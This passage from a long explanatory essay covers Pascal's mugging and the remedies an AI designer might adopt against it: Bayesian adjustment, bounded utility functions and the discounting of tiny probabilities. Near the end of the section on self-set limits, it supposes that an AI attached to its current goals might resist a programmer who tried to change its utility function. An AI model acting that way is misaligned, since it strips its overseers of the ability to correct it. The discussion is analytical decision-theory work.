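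BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by their reviews, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66 stars. If you do the same for the restaurants, the new one scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70. The imaginary reviews work as a prior, which matters more when there are fewer real reviews.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei worked out for GiveWell. Suppose the values of the actions open to you follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation p. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are, and about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Someone estimates that a particular action has value X, and the error in such estimates follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Your adjusted estimate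 is then an average of m and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

(m/p² + X/s²) / (1/p² + 1/s²)

If we measure value so that m is 0 and p is 1, the formula simplifies to X/(1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 then falls to 5. With an error of 10, it falls to about 0.1, which you can almost ignore.

Karnofsky thinks the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets the error equal to the claim itself. With s = X, the adjusted value is

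X / (1 + X²)

The expected value of the mugger's promise is highest when X, the amount he promises, is 1. It falls as he promises more, and for large claims it is just under 1/X. By contrast, many people try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the mugger's claim is worthless and multiplying X by the remaining 0.01%.

| Claimed value X | Karnofsky's adjusted value | 0.01% of X |
|---|---|---|
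| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | 1 |
| a googol | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁶ |

The adjusted value depends heavily on the assumption about the error. If s stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, and the mugger could make it as large as he liked. If s² grew only in proportion to X, the adjusted value would level off instead of shrinking.

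Karnofsky objected to estimating expected value with formulas full of guesses, not to expected value as a goal. He thought intuition often gives better estimates, and even said he had more confidence in his intuitions than in this framework. A donor can follow that advice, but an AI's designer has to decide what the machine will use in place of intuition.

### What the bell curve assumes

The main reply is Kaas (2013), *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which MIRI funded. Kaas points out that Karnofsky's prior, a bell curve, almost rules out extreme values from the start. At X standard deviations from the mean, the curve's height is e^(−X²/2) times its height at the center. At ten standard deviations, that is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²².

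Kaas suggests imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if a certain claim is true and is otherwise fair. After dozens of heads in a row, most people would start to believe the claim. With Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 becomes as credible as a value of 0 after 72 heads. A value of 100 takes about 7,200 heads, and a googol takes about 7 × 10¹⁹⁹. The leverage penalty is much milder, since about 332 heads would overcome it for a googol lives.

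This prior also fits the data on actual charities poorly. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending aimed at saving lives in rich countries. On a bell curve, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is less than one in hundreds of billions.

Karnofsky answered that every model is a simplification, and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of a value of at least X falls faster than X rises. Priors much milder than his also meet this condition. In one of Kaas's examples, the chance that a million dollars can save at least 1,000 lives is one in 1,000, and the chance that it can save at least 100,000 is one in a million. The stakes are 100 times higher but the probability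 is 1,000 times lower, so the bigger claim counts for less. Still, a person could plausibly find enough evidence to overcome odds of a million to one.

The Solomonoff prior doesn't meet the condition, because a short program can specify an enormous payoff. Karnofsky took such results as a reason to reject any prior that falls too slowly. Kaas replied that Karnofsky's prior is dogmatic, an objection the leverage penalty also faces. Karnofsky's prior is harder to defend because it is more extreme and has no argument like Hanson's to support it.

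Karnofsky said you can extend his analysis to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that this is the wrong distribution for Pascal's mugger. A log-normal distribution can also give the opposite result. Suppose the logarithms of the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the logarithm of an estimate also has a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value of a claim X is then about 1.3 × √X. This is a huge reduction, but a claim of a googol is still worth more than 10⁵⁰.

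Neither curve fits the mugging well, since the mugger will almost certainly deliver nothing, and otherwise will deliver everything he promised. For bets like this, Kaas uses a model in which the true value is either 0 or the full estimate E. The expected value is then E multiplied by the probability that the estimate is right, so it again depends on how fast this probability falls as E grows.

It is also possible to count the prior twice. Karnofsky's formula is for raw estimates, and Kaas warns against applying it to a figure that already takes the prior into account. When Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, that estimate already reflects a lifetime of dealing with people. Likewise, an AI with a Solomonoff prior has already made its Bayesian adjustment when it calculates that it should pay. You can give it a different prior, but it has no further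 correction to make.

### Refusing to be threatened

The mugging also differs from a simple long shot because it can involve an adversary, as *On expected utility, part 2* points out. An agent known to pay will attract more muggers. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if you owned all the money in the world and paid ten dollars each time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward, you would still be 94% likely to run out before receiving one.

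The post treats threats and offers differently. It recommends committing in advance to ignoring all threats, which makes threatening you pointless, and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. According to the post, Yudkowsky's version of the problem then disappears because it is a threat.

Bostrom's mugger offers a trade and makes no threat. If Pascal refuses, he is no worse off than if they had never met. If the mugger is honest, he gets 10 livres and Pascal gets 10¹⁸ happy days, so both are better off. A policy of ignoring threats and accepting good trades therefore tells Pascal to pay. Pascal could commit himself to refusing offers as well, but an honest benefactor who learned of this would leave him alone, just as an honest blackmailer would, and Pascal would lose the 10¹⁸ days. The stranger in "Pascal's Muggle" is also a benefactor.

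Even against threats, a commitment never to pay is less useful to an unbounded expected-utility maximizer than it sounds. Suppose a Matrix Lord threatens only those he expects to pay, and always keeps his word. He spares his 3↑↑↑↑3 victims if the AI pays, and doesn't threaten them if he knows it never pays, so the commitment saves only five dollars. But a second Matrix Lord might make the threat whatever the AI's policy is, and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if it refuses. A policy of paying might also attract a third, who takes the money and kills them anyway. Whether the AI should commit itself depends on which of the last two is more likely, by however small a margin, so the strategic reply has the same weakness as cancellation.

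Kaas adds that changing the story can make strategy irrelevant. For instance, a physicist might tell the AI that a natural process has a tiny chance of destroying 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and that a five-dollar part would prevent it. The AI then has nobody to deter, but the calculation is the same.

Pascal does have one good strategic reason to turn down offers. Paying attracts more crooks, which makes any particular mugger less likely to be honest. With 1,000 times as many crooks and no more Operators, the probability falls from one in 10¹⁶ to about one in 10¹⁹. But the mugger can offset that by promising 1,000 times as many days.

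## Should the agent's utility function have an upper limit?

The mugger can respond to any probability Pascal names by promising more. This works only because Pascal's utility has no upper limit. A designer could give an AI a bounded utility function, whose values stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. Bigger promises would then soon make little difference.

Suppose an AI values a world with n happy lives at

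U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/10¹⁰)

Suppose a utility function with an upper limit of 1 values an empty world at 0, ten billion lives at about 0.63, and a hundred billion at about 0.99995. Every extra life makes the world better, but by less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1. However many people already exist, the most that could still be gained is worth 10¹⁰ times as much as the next life. If the AI thinks the mugger has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, his promise is therefore worth at most a millionth of a life, even if he promises 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the five dollars he wants would save a thousandth of a life on average, so the AI refuses him.

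If utilities lie between 0 and 1, very unlikely hypotheses can change an expected utility no more than they can change a forecast, so the expected utility sums that de Blanc studied would converge.

The upper limit has to cover everything the AI values. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues for bounded utility and discusses a reader's warning that an AI which sees little value in 3↑↑↑3 happy copies of Alice might still pay the mugger to make one Alice 3↑↑↑3 times as happy.

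### What the axioms require

Escaping the mugger is a convenient reason to cap utility, but there is also a formal argument for a cap. Expected utility theory rests on theorems showing that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that this theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, so it allows unbounded utility.

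Leonard Savage's 1954 version also derives your probabilities from your preferences, and it covers infinite gambles. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states Savage's result that preferences satisfy his seven axioms if and only if they maximize expected utility for some probability measure and some bounded utility function.

The limit comes from Savage's seventh axiom, which says that an option better than every outcome of a gamble is at least as good as the gamble itself. Without a limit, a St Petersburg game could offer prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility. Cutting the first prize from 2 to 1 makes the game worse, since it then pays less half the time and never pays more. But the worse game still has an infinite expected value, so it is better than any single prize in the original. By the axiom, the worse game is then at least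 as good as the original, which is a contradiction. If utility has a limit, nobody can construct the game, because its prizes would eventually have to exceed that limit.

According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Karl Menger saw in 1934 that avoiding the St Petersburg paradox requires a bounded utility function, and Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem to that effect in 1970.

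Savage didn't know at first that his axioms imply a bounded utility function. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces this result to two assumptions. One is that you can divide the possibilities into infinitely many events, each with a probability above zero, such as the possible numbers of tosses it takes for a coin to land heads. The other is that you have preferences over every possible act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to events.

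A defender of unbounded utility can give up the assumption about acts. *Utility need not be bounded* describes revised axioms that exclude the most extreme infinite gambles. The post compares this to measuring the area under a curve. A sine wave that goes on forever has no defined total area, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit.

In the comments, a reader asks what you should do if a man says he is God and offers you one of these excluded games for $1,000. The post's author answers that such offers are outside the theory and get basically no credence. The reader compares this to getting around Arrow's theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble.

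A person can probably accept the restriction, since nobody is going to offer us these games. It is much less useful for an AI with a Solomonoff prior, because de Blanc's proof shows that every ordinary option is a wild gamble for an agent with unbounded utility. If the AI had no preferences among wild gambles, it would have no preference even about whether to press a key.

*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps the wild gambles and gives up a different axiom, continuity. Under continuity, if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Without it, a gamble can be infinitely better than a sure thing, so even a tiny chance of the gamble is better than the sure thing.

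### Bets that lose however the coin lands

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents Vann McGee's argument for an upper limit, which is that an agent without one will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the table shows what each bet pays, in units of utility, depending on when that happens.

| | Tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
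| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected value of 1. Bet 2, for example, loses 4 half the time and wins 12 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is −2 + 3 = 1. The agent therefore accepts every bet on the endless list and ends up losing 1 for certain. This requires the prizes to keep growing, so an agent whose utility has an upper limit would eventually refuse.

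McGee conceded that no mortal will ever be offered infinitely many bets, though he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that. The agent does nothing foolish at any finite point, since its first thousand bets are worth 1,000 in expectation. One commenter on the post thinks the example is only a fact about infinite series. Adding up the table by rows gives 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, while adding it up by columns gives −1, because some infinite series have no single sum.

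*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an example that avoids this objection because it involves only two choices. Lin values every dollar equally, without limit, and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to an identical game with a different coin, and to add $100. The taxi to meet him costs only $50, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that his coin has already been tossed and his ticket won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever his ticket had won.

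Expected utility theorists usually say that this kind of predictable loss shows what is wrong with people who break Savage's rules in everyday cases. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts that reasoning should accept it here as well. The only difference is that Lin learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers, which is quite normal. (Before you look out of the window, there is no finite list of exactly what you might see.)

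But they don't conclude that utility must be bounded. Maggie, another of their characters, thinks that going to the aquarium is infinitely better than going to the park, and that the park is better than staying at home. Real numbers can't represent her preferences, but she avoids Lin's trouble because her options can't keep getting twice as good forever. This is a gap in the argument for an upper limit, but it doesn't help the designer of an AI. Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of going to the aquarium, so a mugger could easily exploit her by offering a tiny one.

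### A hundred billion lives for certain

An upper limit on utility has a drawback even outside Pascal's mugging. Suppose utility runs from 0, with nobody alive, up to a limit of 1. The AI must choose between 10¹¹ lives for certain and a 99.99% chance of some larger number, with nobody alive if the gamble fails. The certain option has a utility of about 0.99995. The gamble's expected utility is below 0.9999, however large the number is, so the AI turns down a 99.99% chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

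Many people find this unacceptable, and it gets worse if the lives belong to people who are already in danger. Suppose a trillion people will die unless the AI acts. It can take a 99.99% chance of rescuing all of them, or it can rescue a random tenth of them for certain. Each person has a 99.99% chance of survival under the first plan and a 10% chance under the second, yet the AI picks the second. In the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a reader cites Kosonen's finding that bounded utility functions can conflict in this way with the principle of choosing what gives everyone better prospects.

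The AI would also kill to reduce small risks. If a civilization of 200 billion people had a one in 10,000 chance of being wiped out, the expected loss would be 20 million deaths. The AI would kill half the population, 100 billion people, if that were the only way to remove the risk.

Others think a ceiling accurately describes what they care about. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarizes Robert Aumann's argument about a person who expects a long and happy life. If that person's utility had no limit, some prize would be worth a gamble that almost certainly ends in death, but most of us can't think of one. Anyone who would refuse a one in 10,000 risk of human extinction, whatever the reward, would make the same choice as the AI in the 99.99% gamble.

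*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also appeals to introspection. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to matter less than the last, as if the world were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would never have this experience, since they could always add more.

It is hard to know whether this is a limit on value or on imagination. Russell and Isaacs mention a well-known experiment in which one group of people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would to save 2,000. Few of us would conclude that the other 18,000 birds are worthless. A reader of the post adds that the feeling of approaching an optimum may come from people getting used to pleasures, and that it is less convincing for suffering, which might get worse without limit.

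Refusing every such gamble is known as timidity, and the alternatives to it have unpleasant consequences of their own.

### How to mug an agent with a ceiling

A mugger can still exploit a bounded agent if he asks for little enough. The AI above values the best possible promise at 10¹⁰ lives, so it will pay five dollars for that promise if it thinks the chance of the mugger keeping it is better than one in 10¹³. Bostrom's mugger isn't credible enough, but a mugger with a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping his word, by the AI's estimate, would get the money. He couldn't get more than about $50, however much he promised.

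Threats are more effective, especially in a good world. Suppose 10¹¹ people are alive and the mugger threatens to kill them all. The AI's utility is so close to its upper limit that saving one more life would raise it by only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while losing everyone would lower it by nearly 1. Everyone's death is therefore about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ times as bad as failing to save one more person. If the threat has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being real, the AI should pay the mugger up to about $110.

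An agent that simply counted lives would pay five cents. For this threat, the ceiling makes the AI a much easier victim.

An upper limit also distorts the AI's other priorities. Suppose the designer adds a small separate term for money, which makes a dollar worth a millionth of the first life. At 10¹¹ lives, one more life is worth only about $45, so the AI would let somebody die to save $50.

Limiting the utility function guarantees that expected utility is well defined, but whether the AI chooses sensibly also depends on the function's shape. The simplest bounded function has just two values, 1 for futures that meet some standard and 0 for all others. If the world already meets the standard and will continue to, no promised payoff can raise the AI's utility, so it has no reason to accept a mugger's offer. But if only a perfect civilization counts as 1, a good civilization counts as 0, the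 same as a dead planet. An AI whose best plan for perfection had a 10⁻⁹⁹ chance of success would risk everything on that plan, because its utility would be 0 if it failed and 0 if it never tried.

### Where to put the ceiling

The number 10¹⁰ in the formula determines how quickly the AI's utility approaches its ceiling. If it were 10¹³ instead, a mugger as credible as Bostrom's could barely get his five dollars. An AI that still cared about the difference between half and all of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that Yudkowsky imagined would need this number to be around 10⁸⁰, and would then pay five dollars for a chance of one in 10⁸³.

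One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* sees a dilemma here. A limit low enough to matter in practice looks like the mistake people made about the birds, of caring hardly more about much larger numbers. A limit so high that it has to be written in Knuth's up-arrow notation is in practice no different from having none. The post favors a very high limit, somewhat but not wildly above the value of the best future that advanced AI might bring. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it requires knowing roughly how good the future can get. If the estimate is too low, the AI will hardly care about most of what it could achieve.

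For some functions, the AI would also need to know how many people have lived in the past. Take U(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰), which also has a ceiling of 1, and let n include everyone who has ever lived. Suppose the AI can either add 10 billion lives for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 100 billion. If nobody has lived before, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.50 against 0.45. If 100 billion people have, the gamble does, 0.93 against 0.92. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, since the population of ancient Egypt shouldn't affect whom we help today. The objection doesn't apply to the exponential function, where past lives shrink the difference between the two options but never change which is better.

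The designer may also be unsure whether value has a limit. Suppose the AI gives 99.9% weight to the bounded exponential function and 0.1% to a simple count of lives, scaled so that both agree about the first life. The weighted average has no upper limit, so the mugger can still succeed by multiplying his promise by about 1,000. To prevent this, the designer must cap the average itself, but then the AI would not act fully on a view that it estimates might be correct.

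A person who finds that their upper limit is in the wrong place can change it, but for a powerful AI, someone would have to choose one limit on everyone's behalf, and people disagree about gambles like these. Asking them wouldn't settle the matter if their answers are no more sensitive to scale than they were about the birds.

### Could the AI set its own limit?

An AI that started without an upper limit on its utility function might decide to add one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* lists three conditions that would probably hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its utility function: the AI expects the change to bring better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would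 therefore probably keep its utility function unchanged.

The paper's paperclip maximizer protects itself from blackmail by attaching an enormous penalty to giving in and making sure potential blackmailers know about it. This might work against ordinary criminals, but if the AI still values paperclips without limit, any finite penalty is too small. If it sets the penalty at a googol paperclips, the mugger can threaten a googolplex.

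A true upper limit on utility would stop the mugger, but the AI is unlikely to adopt one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the ability to self-modify is harmless if an agent judges future outcomes by its current utility function. An agent that counts every life equally would judge that a limit would make it ignore almost all of the lives it might save. With a Solomonoff prior, it couldn't compare keeping its utility function with changing it, because neither would have a finite expected utility.

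The same attachment to present goals would make a badly chosen upper limit hard to correct. An AI with a scale of 10¹⁰ would see little reason to raise it to 10⁸⁰, since by its current standards nearly all the extra lives would be worth almost nothing. It might even resist a programmer who tried to change it, because the new version would take risks with the first 100 billion lives that the old version considers reckless.

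## Should the agent ignore very small probabilities?

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger by limiting how much his offer can be worth to the agent. A designer who wants every extra life to count in full could instead change the decision rule, most simply by having the agent treat very small probabilities as zero.

### One chance in 144,768

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in 1714 as an answer to his own St Petersburg game. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected winnings. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. The agent picks a threshold, ignores every outcome less probable than that, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Then it maximizes expected utility as usual.

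There is no obvious place to put the threshold. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects some proposals. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on any given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody worried about it. Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion because he is willing to ignore the chance of about 50 tails in a row. The St Petersburg game is worth about $13 with Buffon's threshold, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's.

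Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a one in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability is five times as high, so Pascal can keep his wallet however many happy days the mugger promises. But if Pascal had thought the mugger ten times as likely to keep his promise, the offer would have counted in full, and a large enough promise would have justified handing over everything he owned.

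Suppose an AI has no limit on its utility and ignores possibilities below a threshold of one in a million. It will do almost anything to prevent a sufficiently terrible disaster if the chance is 1.1 in a million, but nothing if the chance is 0.9 in a million. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that agents that exclude unlikely possibilities are also indifferent, below the threshold, between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same odds.

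### How many deals fit into a lifetime?

Kaj Sotala's 2015 post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive the threshold from the agent's circumstances. People often justify expected value by what happens on average. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because ten such deals bring in about a dollar. Now suppose someone offers you 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and you think the chance of getting them is 10⁻²¹. If you took one such deal every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion in all, there is a 99.9999999998% chance that none would pay off, so you would almost certainly never see the average return that was supposed to justify the deal.

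Kosonen's variation on Bostrom's dialogue shows how badly maximizing expected value can turn out. Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity every fifty years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of getting heads at least once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. The expected prize is a thousand happy planets, so Pascal accepts, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

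Sotala's rule is to ignore a probability if, over your whole life, you should expect deals that improbable to pay off fewer than R times. R is a number that expresses your attitude to risk. In Sotala's example, R is 1 and the agent has 1,000 units of time, which it can fill with one of three actions:

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime utility by Sotala's rule |
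|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1/10¹⁴ | unimaginably large | about 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

A plain expected-utility maximizer would spend its life on B. Sotala's agent chooses C.

Sotala couldn't decide how to set R. Most people never have a serious car crash, so with R at 1 you wouldn't bother to wear a seat belt. A lower R fixes that, but one reader complained that you are then just declaring the level at which you are willing to stop worrying. The same reader asked about a near-infinitely bad catastrophe. If you live 80 years, then with R at 1 you should ignore the catastrophe if it strikes every 80.01 years on average, but devote your life to preventing it if it strikes every 79.99 years.

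This reader also proposed an "Inverse Lottery" to get rich from people who follow the rule. Ten thousand people each take a ticket. All but one receive a dollar, and the last pays $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will take a ticket, and the organizer makes $10,001 every time.

The rule also suits people better than machines, because an agent that lives longer or acts faster has to take smaller probabilities seriously. An AI that could make a billion deals a second would reach 10¹⁶ deals in about four months, and it could then no longer ignore Bostrom's mugger under the rule. If the AI can copy itself, the designer also has to decide whether a lifetime covers one copy or all of them. Sotala similarly asks whether the rule should serve a person or a whole species.

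### Small risks add up

Which outcomes a threshold excludes also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is again one in a million, and a chemical plant has a one in 10,000 chance of exploding this year. Any of 1,000 valves could cause the explosion, and all are equally likely to. If the agent lists these as separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 10 million. The agent then ignores all 1,000 and concludes that the plant can't explode.

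Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as the same outcome. This solves the problem if all the explosions are equally bad. But if each valve would injure a slightly different number of people, the AI has 1,000 different outcomes again. In the extreme case, a dart lands on a board where every point has a different utility. The probability of hitting any exact point is zero, so the agent would have to ignore everything that could happen.

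Risks can also escape notice because they come one at a time. Suppose the AI takes a 0.9 in a million risk of disaster, which is below its threshold, and does so a million times. The probability that disaster strikes at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.59

In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued that Nicolausian discounting goes wrong over a series of choices. Monton and Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The AI would then see a 59% risk and stop. This reply works well if the AI faces the same choice a million times, but less well if the risks come from a million different sources and the AI doesn't know how many are still to come.

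The problem is harder still when the choices belong to different agents. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a million defense systems, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting it. Firing them all gives a 59% chance of saving the world, but if each operator ignores their own system's tiny chance, nobody fires. The operators could agree to consider what they can achieve as a group. But then whether one operator should fire depends on how many others there are, even if the others are far away and beyond that operator's influence.

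The same problem can arise when a risk is spread over many potential victims. When someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, each person in the crowd enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit. An agent that discounts small probabilities would judge the shot good for every one of them, even though the bullet will probably injure somebody.

### Repairing the rule

An even simpler fault is that the rule breaks the principle of dominance, which says that you should prefer an option that might turn out better and can't turn out worse. An agent that follows the rule will be indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a one in two million chance of winning a million dollars.

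An obvious repair is to use small probabilities as tiebreakers. Kosonen shows that this fails too, with an example in which the threshold is 3% and a dollar is worth one unit of utility:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A, and in state 2 it pays $90 more. But the chance of winning $100 is below the threshold for both options, so the agent assumes it won't happen. A then has a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, which is worth about $5.05. B has a 49% chance of $10 out of the remaining 98%, which is worth $5. A comes out ahead because the agent counts its $10 in state 2 but ignores B's $100 there. There is no tie to break, so the agent chooses A.

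You could ignore improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes, and compare the options two at a time. This gets the last example right but can make preferences go in a circle. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is now 2%:

- **A** pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and nothing otherwise.
- **B** always pays $10.
- **C** pays $1,000 on a 1, and $1 otherwise.

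The agent prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold and is worth $20. It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of $1,000. When it compares C with A, it treats the numbers 1 and 2 as separate states, because the options pay the same on a 1 but not on a 2. It ignores both states and prefers C for the extra dollar. So you could charge this agent a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, and it would have A again and three cents less.

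A more promising version, called tail discounting, orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and trims a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end. It no longer matters how the AI lists the valves in the chemical plant, because all 1,000 explosions lie at the bad end, with a combined probability of 100 in a million. Trimming removes 1 in a million and leaves 99 in a million. Tail discounting also respects dominance.

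The weakness of ignoring very small probabilities is that it breaks the axiom of independence. This axiom says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should also prefer a one-in-four chance of the first to a one-in-four chance of the second. Kosonen argues that breaking it exposes the agent to a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines this as a series of choices in which the victim ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

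For example, suppose the threshold is one in a million and the AI is offered a two in a million chance of $10 billion. Trimming removes half of that chance, so the gamble is worth about $10,000 to the AI, and it would give up $100 for it. But a one in four chance of the same gamble is only a 0.5 in a million chance of $10 billion, which is below the threshold and so worth nothing to the AI.

Now suppose the AI has a ticket worth $25, which pays $100 if two coin tosses both land heads. A dealer announces that if the ticket wins, he will offer to swap the $100 for the gamble. The AI knows it would accept, but before the tosses, a one-in-four chance at the gamble is worth nothing to it. So it pays the dealer $10 to go away. It could have kept the ticket without paying him by planning to refuse the swap.

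The AI could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, which may be easier for a machine than for a person. But it would then sometimes have to refuse a gamble worth $10,000 by its own rule because of coin tosses that have already happened. Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine small-probability discounting as a theory of rationality. But the problems don't show that unlimited expected-utility maximization is any better. In *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), Kosonen explains that such maximization is also open to a money pump, which works like the St Petersburg ticket that cost Lin her taxi fare.

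Other versions of discounting may have trouble too. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems ignorable. An agent that ignores small probabilities needs a procedure to tell these lotteries from muggings. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either makes the agent give in to tiny chances of huge payoffs or gives it circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

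Kosonen also describes a version without a numerical threshold, in which you first rule out everything you know to be false and then maximize expected utility. Most people would explain their refusal in a similar way, by saying they know the mugger is lying. But an AI would need a rule for when it knows something, and if being 99.9999% sure is enough, that rule amounts to a threshold of one in a million.

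### Tarsney's uncertain universe

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, starts with a principle that almost nobody disputes and asks how much follows from it, rather than starting with expected utility and removing the parts that cause trouble.

The principle is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff, it is at least as likely to pay at least that much, and for some payoff it is more likely to. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads, because both give you a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the second gives you any chance of $2.

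In Tarsney's theory, you may choose any option that no other option dominates. This sounds far too permissive. It would let you prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person.

Uncertainty about how much good there is in the rest of the universe rescues the theory. Suppose you care about the total, and you can either do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates. But suppose everything else is worth an unknown number of lives, and consider the probability that the total reaches 1,000. Winning the gamble raises the total to at least 1,000 if everything else is worth 998 or 999, and losing lowers it below 1,000 if everything else is worth exactly 1,000. If those three values each have a probability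 of about b, the gamble adds ½ × 2b to the probability of reaching 1,000 and subtracts ½ × b, for a net increase of about ½b.

The gamble dominates only if this is true for every possible total, which it is as long as your probabilities never change by more than a factor of two over a range of three lives. Tarsney proves that if your uncertainty is wide enough and its tails fall off no faster than exponentially, any option with higher expected value comes to dominate its rival. A bell curve doesn't qualify, because its tails fall off faster than that. He argues that our uncertainty has such tails, since nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe.

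This takes far more uncertainty with long shots. In one of Tarsney's examples, you are 95% sure that the value of everything else is within 500 lives of some central figure. You can do nothing, or you can take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving some larger number of lives.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favors it if p is above | Dominance requires it if p is above |
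|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | about 0.30% |

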